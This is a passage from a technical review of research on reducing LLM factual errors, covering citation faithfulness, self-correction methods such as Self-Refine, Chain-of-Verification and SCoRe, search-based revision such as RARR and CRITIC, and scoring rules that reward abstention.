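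The case for faithfulness is strongest when readers can't easily check whether the sources support an answer. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may trust an answer because the model appears to have worked from them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) similarly notes that citations can lend false credibility to an answer the model gave from memory. Many readers don't check at all. *FACTUM* (2026) refers to research in which the number of citations influenced people even when the sources didn't support the claims.

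Faithfulness also matters when facts change. A model that learned an old legal deadline in training may repeat it even though every retrieved page gives the new one. The cited page then contradicts the answer, so carefully comparing the two would reveal the error.

Checking whether a cited source supports a claim would not catch selective citation. Suppose a search returns five studies of a drug, and four find no benefit while one finds some. A model that remembers the drug as effective can say so and cite the one favourable study. That study exists, is relevant and supports the sentence, but a model that had relied on all five would have reached a different conclusion. The planting tests and the tests with altered numbers don't cover this, because none of them used sources that disagree with one another.

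## Can a model correct its draft without outside evidence?

In intrinsic self-correction, a model checks its draft from memory instead of citing sources. This requires only a few more runs of the same model. One objection is that a model able to give the right answer should have given it the first time. Revision can therefore help only where the second pass computes something the first did not.

### Self-Refine

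In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. They repeated the last two steps until the feedback called for no more changes, up to a limit of four times.

"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" tested whether models improve their drafts by critiquing and revising them. It covered seven tasks, such as speeding up code and inventing acronyms, but none that tested factual claims. Most scores rose a lot. For example, the preference score for GPT-4's replies in a dialogue rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On school maths problems, however, the three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified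 the wrong answers.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced general feedback with specific questions:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that check individual claims.
3. It answers each question in a separate run, without seeing the draft.
4. It receives the draft, the questions and the answers, and writes a final version.

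In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then answers three questions, one about each politician's birthplace. Its answers are Chicago, Queens and Boston, so the final list drops Clinton and Bloomberg.

Hiding the draft matters because a model that sees it may repeat its mistakes. A draft that lists Clinton as a New Yorker, for example, makes "New York" a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on biographies written by Llama 65B. The share of supported claims (FActScore) was 55.9% for the drafts. It rose to 60.8% when the model answered the checking questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7% when it answered them without the draft. Adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%.

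The table shows the best version for each task. The last row is calculated from the average number of facts and the FActScore. The model dates from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

| Llama 65B | Right, draft → final | Wrong, draft → final |
|---|---|---|
| People with a given profession born in a given city, per list | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Members of a Wikipedia category, per list | 0.55 → 0.52 | 4.05 → 1.52 |
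| Facts per biography | 9.3 → 8.8 | 7.3 → 3.5 |

Most of the improvement came from deleting claims. In the first row, the final lists had 77% fewer wrong names but also 36% fewer right ones. Deleting names at random would have removed equal shares of both, so the check was better than chance at picking out errors. On average, each biography lost about four wrong facts and only about 0.5 right ones.

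On short factual questions with several correct answers, the model also gave a larger share of those answers after revision (46%, up from 38%).

In this case, the second pass computed something new by answering checking questions that were easier than the original task. Only about 17% of the names in the first lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual people correctly. Dhuliawala and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had stored facts it failed to use in the longer answer. The direction of the question probably matters too, since saying where Bloomberg was born is easier than thinking of people born in Boston.

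The wording of the questions made a smaller difference. For the Wikipedia categories, 22% of the final entries were right with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare Chain-of-Verification with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as a vote over several drafts. As Huang notes in the 2026 survey, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both rely on the same model memory that produced the draft. A false claim that the model has learned will usually pass the check.

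### Fixes and breakages

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and then revises its answers. Revision fixes 20% of the 30 wrong answers, which adds 6 right ones, and breaks 10% of the 70 right answers, which removes 7. The number of right answers falls to 69, even though the model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one.

If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks, accuracy changes by

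$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ab$$

Revision raises accuracy only if $f/b > a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy before revision, $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers the model fixes, and $b$ is the fraction of right answers it breaks. A model that starts at 70% accuracy must fix wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it breaks right ones. At 95% accuracy, it must fix them at more than 19 times that rate.

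*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives this formula and two results that illustrate it. Llama 3.1 8B, on school maths problems, and Llama 3.1 70B, on yes/no reading questions, each fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started at only 17.4%. The larger model changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89.3%.

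The 25.5-point gain is a poor guide to how much revision helps in ordinary use. In their tests of contrastive decoding, Yu and colleagues measured 77.2% for the same 8B model on the same maths test, without any revision. Something in Zhang's first pass, perhaps the prompt or a length limit, must have lowered the model's score.

Zhang tested 29 open models in all. Revising the draft lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

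### Gains that relied on an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several earlier successes at self-correction had depended on an answer key. In those experiments, a program checked each answer against the key and stopped revision once the answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, the model also got another guess after every wrong answer.

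They repeated the tests with and without the key. Without it, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again.

| Correct answers | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
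| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, facts from memory | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy probably collapsed on the common-sense questions because the wrong options look relevant, so a request to find problems with the answer can push the model towards another option. Accuracy still fell when Huang and colleagues tried several wordings of the request on two other models. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, or 100 for the factual questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

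Weak first prompts had inflated some other gains from self-revision. One Self-Refine task was to write a text that included 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. ChatGPT's coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67% with feedback. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without revision, and revising lowered it to 75.1%.

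Earlier comparisons had also given revision more computation than the baseline. In one popular method, called debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. When both methods used nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on school maths, while a simple vote over independent answers scored 88.2%.

### The same error in the model's own text and in a user's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a user's message claims that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the test inserts that claim at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there.

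Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 60% of the errors in a user's text and 21% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%.

The gap seems to come from training. In the usual instruction datasets, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Reasoning models had little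 or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure applies to a type of model that developers now use less for difficult questions.

The main tests also used planted errors. When models' own mistakes in maths and factual answers were presented as a user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The main tests also contain no correct text, so they measure only how often models fix errors, and "Wait" could make a model abandon right answers too.

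### Where a second look helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the clearest gains on satisfiability problems (SAT), which ask for true or false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. The table compares these problems with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Fixed and broken answers are percentages of all questions.

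| Model | SAT, correct | Fixed / broken | HLE, correct | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9 / 0 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5 / 0.4 | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6 / 0.4 | 16.5% → 23.5% | 15.5 / 8.5 |

On the logic problems, revision fixed many answers and broke almost none. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11 of every 100 questions right, then abandoned 8.5 of those 11 correct answers. Its score still rose slightly, but the gain may not come from checking. With five options per question, a model that starts at 11% could replace every answer with another option chosen at random and score about 22%. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote or a fresh attempt, which would help show whether checking caused the gain.

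They also had two models rate how easy the answers in each part of a third, broader test were to check. Revision helped more in the parts that the models rated easier to check.

People seem to benefit more than models do from reviewing their first answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave crowdworkers and models the same tasks and then showed them their first answers. On multiple-choice questions about the reasoning behind a maths answer, the crowdworkers improved from 83.0% to 88.0%. Five models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. The newer GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

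The models had some ability to spot their mistakes, since they changed wrong answers to these questions 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They were worse at finding the right answers. When Tao and colleagues told them which answers were wrong, the models corrected between 17% and 41% of them. Picking one of the three remaining options at random would have corrected 33%, and only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did better.

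However, the experiment required models to give their answer before a one- or two-sentence explanation, so a model without a reasoning mode had to choose before it could work anything out. The prompt also described the first answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. On a second task, rating film reviews, revision made all five models less accurate, but accuracy fell less with a more neutral prompt.

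A model can sometimes correct its draft without outside information, because the extra computation can find mistakes in the first attempt. A logic formula, for example, contains all the information needed to check a solution. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that such revision can't reduce uncertainty about the answer is therefore too strong. It also has an exception in their own results. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering again from scratch, a significant difference.

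### Deciding whether to revise

A system could also revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, using signals from the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%.

The classifiers were less useful elsewhere. Revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7% on the questions about cause and effect, but its classifier blocked the useful revisions and left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls the results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the final tests were independent of the choice of settings.

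The revision instruction also affects how many right answers a model changes to wrong ones. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. When the instruction pressed the models harder to switch, the number of right answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

### Training a model to revise

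A natural way to teach a model to revise is to fine-tune it on wrong answers followed by right ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained this way learns to correct the mistakes in the examples, which differ from the mistakes it makes after training. It may also learn to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which scores just as well on the training problems as revising a wrong answer.

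Their method, SCoRe, has the model practise on its own mistakes, with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. This keeps the model from making both attempts the same. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

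$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the model gets a reward of 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with fixed and broken answers as shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Broken |
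|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe training raised accuracy on second attempts by 23 points. Better first attempts account for 7.4 of these points, changing fewer right answers to wrong ones for 14.4, and correcting more wrong answers for only 1.2. The training therefore mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The revision prompt began by warning that there might be an error in the solution, which may explain why the model spoiled so many right answers before training. With the Self-Refine method, the model without SCoRe training spoiled right answers on only 4.2% of problems.

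On programming problems, SCoRe did more to improve the corrections themselves. The model corrected a wrong draft on 15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9%, and made a correct draft wrong on 3.0%, down from 4.9%.

SCoRe also did well in a comparison that used the same amount of computation for each method. Voting over 32 independent maths solutions improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising each of 16 solutions once and then voting improved it by 10.5 points.

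Later methods still reward changes separately from answers. *SVR* (2026) rewards fixing a wrong answer and adds a bonus for keeping a right one. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes two other successors, S²R, which trains checking and correcting as separate skills, and ReVISE, which trains a model to verify its own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own answers also improved the answers.

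Training of this kind doesn't necessarily help when someone argues with the model. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained two open models with SCoRe and then showed them arguments against a given answer. The average accuracy of the models' first answers rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. But when the given answer was right and the argument was wrong, Qwen3-8B kept the right answer 49.6% of the time, down from 53.4% before training. Gemma-2 9B kept it 31.9% of the time, up from 24.8%.

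An argument against a model's answer is a harder test than a request to look again, and SCoRe doesn't train for it. Abbasloo and Cheng propose training a model on arguments that it writes against its own answers. With this training, both models kept right answers 89.4% of the time, but they also rejected valid corrections more often. Qwen3-8B accepted 58.3% of valid corrections, down from 84.0%.

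### Revising factual claims

Most of this evidence concerns reasoning. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested SCoRe only on maths and code, and the 2026 studies mostly use logic, maths, games and reading comprehension. A model can usually redo a calculation from the information in a maths problem, but when asked for someone's birthplace, it can only try to recall it again.

There is little evidence on whether models can correct recalled facts this way, and most of it is old. Huang and colleagues found no gain on their 100 factual questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues found gains when they broke a long answer into easier questions. This method should help when the model has stored a fact but failed to use it, but it should do little for a short question, because the checking question would be much the same as the original.

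*Do I Really Know?* (2026) comes closest to a factual counterpart of SCoRe. It trains models on examples of answer-checking built from TriviaQA questions. The trained models used the check mainly to decide when not to answer. They withheld many wrong answers and kept more of the right ones than a system that declines whenever its sampled answers disagree.

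## What does outside evidence add to revision?

Revision with outside evidence can correct errors caused by missing knowledge, because a search can supply facts the model never learned. This works only if the search finds the right page and the model uses it to revise its answer.

### RARR: question, search, compare, edit

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that edits a finished draft from any model. They used Google's PaLM, which is long out of date, but later systems keep most of the steps. One of their drafts said that an Indian commission on government pay "was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016". The commission actually submitted its report in November 2015. The system works as follows:

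1. **Question.** The model writes questions that cover each claim in the draft, such as when the commission submitted its report. It does this three times, and the program pools the questions.
2. **Search.** The program sends each question to Google, cuts the top five pages into extracts of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant extract.
3. **Compare.** The model writes down the answer that the draft implies (2016) and the answer that the extract implies (2015), then judges whether they agree.
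4. **Edit.** If they disagree, the model identifies the words to change and rewrites the draft. Otherwise the draft stays as it is.

The program repeats the last two steps for every question, using the latest draft each time, and then attaches up to five extracts as sources. In this case, it changed 2016 to 2015 and made no other changes.

The comparison step prevents needless edits. Without it, the model changed a correct statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It replaced the currents with ships' ballast water because the search had found a general page about invasive species.

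### Support gained and text preserved

Gao and colleagues measured two things. Attribution is the share of sentences that human raters judge fully supported by the attached extracts. Preservation combines a rater's judgement of whether the revision fully keeps the draft's intent (1 or 0) with a count of the characters changed:

$$\text{preservation} = \text{intent} \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{characters changed}}{\text{length of draft}},\; 0\right)$$

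The draft about the commission has two sentences and 131 characters. Correcting the date changes one character, so preservation is 1 − 1/131, or 99%. The correction raises attribution from 50% to 100%.

An editor can score perfectly on attribution by replacing the draft with a retrieved page, or on preservation by changing nothing. EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single sentences, cut the example down to the statement that the commission was created in 2014. The evidence supports that statement, but the edit dropped the report and the name of the commission's head.

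The table compares the two editors on the same drafts, with the same retrieved extracts.

| Drafts | Editor | Attribution | Intent fully kept | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 83.1% |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 84.6% |
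| Replies in a conversation | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

EFEC increased support more than RARR did on all three kinds of draft, partly by dropping sentences. RARR kept the drafts largely intact, but 57 to 72% of their sentences still lacked full support. Support and preservation conflict less for a careful human editor. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had support, preservation was still 88%.

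They combine the two measures in a harmonic mean. For the factual answers, RARR scores 57.0 and EFEC scores 17.1. Attaching the extracts without editing anything would score 52.3 by the same formula, so most of RARR's score on these drafts comes from leaving the text unchanged. Preservation also falls when an editor deletes a false claim. Huang proposes a more useful check of whether the supported content of the original was kept.

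### Where a false date can survive

The wrong year could have stayed in the draft if no question had covered it. Gao and colleagues inspected 40 drafts and found that the questions covered every claim in more than 80% of them.

An error can survive revision if the search returns a page with wrong information. This is more likely when the search query repeats the claim. A search for the claim that California produces the most peaches returned an article that supported it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina. A bad page can also introduce a new error. One draft correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC, but the system changed this to MeTV after finding a page about reruns.

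Finally, RARR **may not correct an error even when it finds the right page**. The model can miss the disagreement between the page and the draft, or the program can discard the edit, since it rejects changes that are large relative to the draft or exceed 50 characters. RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Even a successful edit can leave an error later in the draft. In a draft about whether Homer Simpson can count to five on one hand, RARR corrected his fingers per hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough.

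*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, splits a draft into single claims and estimates the probability that each is true from the passages that support or contradict it. It corrects claims with a probability below 0.5 and deletes those at exactly 0.5, the value a claim keeps if no passage supports or contradicts it. This would remove an unsupported date such as 2016, but also a correct date that the search failed to find. As with DR Tulu's citation reward, deletion raises the share of supported claims without correcting anything.

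### CRITIC with and without search

RARR's tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from re-examining the answer. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. In its method, the model answers a question and then criticises its answer, writing search queries as it goes. For each query, the program inserts a short extract from the top page. The model finishes its critique using these extracts and answers again, up to three times.

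The control condition used the same instructions without the search engine, so the model had to make up the evidence itself. The table shows exact-match accuracy for the early-2023 version of ChatGPT on 500 questions from each set. The figures are too old to indicate what current models would score, but few later studies include this control.

| ChatGPT, 2023 | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
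| First answer | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Revised without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Revised with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Vote over ten answers, no search | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| Revised with search, wrong answers only | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |

On average, revision added 6.7 points with search and 1.5 without it. For an older model, text-davinci-003, revision added 5.4 points with search and lowered the score by 0.4 without it. Most of the gain on factual questions therefore came from the evidence found through search. On TriviaQA, though, a simple vote did as well as revision with search.

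The last row uses an answer key to keep right answers from being changed. It scores 4 to 8 points higher than ordinary revision with search, which suggests that the model still replaced a fair number of right answers with wrong ones even when it had evidence.

The outside tool mattered less in maths, where a model can redo the calculation. ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve school maths problems, and revision raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could see the results of running them, and to 77.0% when it could not.

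### A second search with newer models

Current systems often search before they write, so it matters more whether a second search helps. Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model drafts an answer from up to five search extracts. The program then searches again with the draft answer added to the question, and the model either keeps its answer or proposes a new one. Fixed rules reject a new answer if, for example, its words don't appear in the evidence the model quotes.

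In one case, the draft named Collin Roesler as the winner of a 2018 oceanography award. The second search found a list naming Annick Bricaud as that year's winner, and the model changed its answer.

The share of correct answers rose from 63.7% to 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% for GPT-5. Claude's final answer differed from its draft on only 5.6% of the questions. These changes corrected 180 wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, or roughly 11% of the wrong answers and 0.3% of the right ones. That ratio is far better than most unaided revision achieves.

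The comparison doesn't prove that searching for the draft answer caused the gain. The revised system saw up to 20 extracts and the baseline at most five, so a larger first search might have done as well. Huang and Deng also tried two other kinds of second pass on 300 HotpotQA questions. One reused only the original question, and the other just asked the model to reconsider. All the variants scored within a narrow range.

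### FineRef: training a model to repair its citations

A model can also learn to check its answer against passages it already has. In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to write an answer with citations, label the citation errors, and write a corrected answer. They distinguish mismatches, where the cited passage doesn't support the sentence, from irrelevant citations, where the passage supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the user's question.

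For each training example, the model wrote a first attempt, two small checking models labelled each citation, and GPT-4o wrote a correction. Only corrections that improved both the citations and the answer were kept. The model was trained on these examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels, good answers, and corrections at least as good as the first attempt. In use, the trained model does all three steps itself, without the checkers or a new search.

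The table shows results on ambiguous factual questions from the ALCE citation test. Citation F1 combines citation recall and precision. CaLF is an earlier method that trains a model to answer in one pass.

| Mistral-Orca-7B | Citation F1 | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|
| FineRef, first attempt | 77.4 | 38.6% |
| FineRef, after correction | 84.7 | 43.1% |
| CaLF, single pass | 81.5 | 41.7% |

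Correction raised FineRef's citation F1 by 7.3 points and its share of expected answers by 4.5 points. But FineRef's first attempts scored lower than CaLF's only attempts, so more than half of each gain only closed that gap. The rewards may have contributed to the weaker first attempts, because they set a lower standard for the first attempt and a weak one is easier to improve on. After correction, FineRef led CaLF by 3.2 points on citations and 1.4 on answers, but the lead on answers is about as large as the variation between training runs.

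### When the feedback is almost perfect

Better searches and checkers only help if the model uses what they find. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use feedback when it is nearly ideal. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and the model being tested tried again, up to ten times. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and often a full solution to work from.

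Specific feedback helped a great deal. On competition maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy with it, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model stopped improving before reaching the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimate it would have achieved if it had used all the feedback. On the maths problems, the best models remained 15 to 25% below that level.

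Depending on the test, they attribute 63 to 100% of Claude 3.7's remaining errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. This probably overstates the problem for trivia questions, because the feedback withheld the answer and a model that has never learned a name can't work it out from a hint. In RARR, by contrast, the evidence contains the correct date.

Feedback also corrected more errors when the models were less confident. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 50 answers per question from two Llama models and checking how much they varied. Feedback corrected almost none of the errors where the answers hardly varied, but 40 to 80% where they varied widely. Errors that survive a vote over many samples therefore also seem to be the hardest to correct with feedback. Asking a model whether it has understood doesn't help identify these errors, because the models answered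 yes more than 95% of the time.

In the newest test, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met requirements a program can check. After each draft, the program accurately listed every remaining violation, stating, for example, how many words to add or delete. The table shows how often a model met all the requirements within eight revisions.

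| Model | Exact word count and required phrases | Required words in set places | Sentence count with other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The two strongest models almost always succeeded, so the paper's title describes the weaker ones better. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better than the larger Qwen3 32B on two of the three tasks. Replacing 2016 with 2015 is a simpler edit than reaching an exact word count, so a strong model should manage it when the feedback identifies the error. But these tasks don't contradict anything a model has learned, and a false date it has memorised may be harder to correct.

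Weaker models often got stuck. In 79 to 90% of failed runs, depending on the task, the model repeated one of its earlier drafts exactly. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the input made two small models much more likely to write something new at the next step, but their final success rates on these stuck cases rose by only 11 and 5 percentage points.

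## When is declining better than answering?

Some errors remain after both revision and a search, and can then be avoided only by withholding the answer. Whether declining is better depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm an error would do.

### Why models answer when they should decline

Kalai and colleagues set out their explanation in a September 2025 OpenAI paper and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, produces errors even if the text contains none. In their account, later training fails to remove many of these errors because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

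The argument about pretraining links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this set: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The test for this classifier is an equal mixture of training statements and randomly chosen errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

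$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model writes, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

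Suppose the training text never mentions someone's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on the half of the test mixture where the date is correct. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a randomly chosen date is wrong.

For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing, which rests on the idea that if many facts appear only once in a sample, the sample probably leaves out many others. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because the training text repeats them often.

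The bound applies to calibrated models straight after pretraining. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, so hallucination isn't inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for any model a computer can run. For each model, they define the right answer to some question as something other than what the model writes, and they count declining as a hallucination too. Their proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that every model must make false statements.

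After pretraining, developers choose between models and methods largely by their test scores. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten popular tests listed in OpenAI's 2025 paper, nine give no credit for declining and one gives partial credit.

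### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above 0 when $p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering is therefore better than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

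With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so declining is better. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so answering is better.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false capacity limit for a lift. The table applies three penalties to the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published for two of its models.

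| Score per 100 questions | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (24 right, 75 wrong) | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 right, 26 wrong) | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Declining every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older model leads only when errors cost nothing. With either penalty, declining every question would beat both models.

### Do models follow a stated rule?

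Kalai and colleagues added the rule to the SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they still answered too often.

The scoring rule changed whether it looked worthwhile to have a model decline when its two answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, declining in these cases lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models improved as well.

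Smaller models seem to react to the wording of an abstention rule and not to its threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they declined 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points with that line, and by 5.5 points without it.

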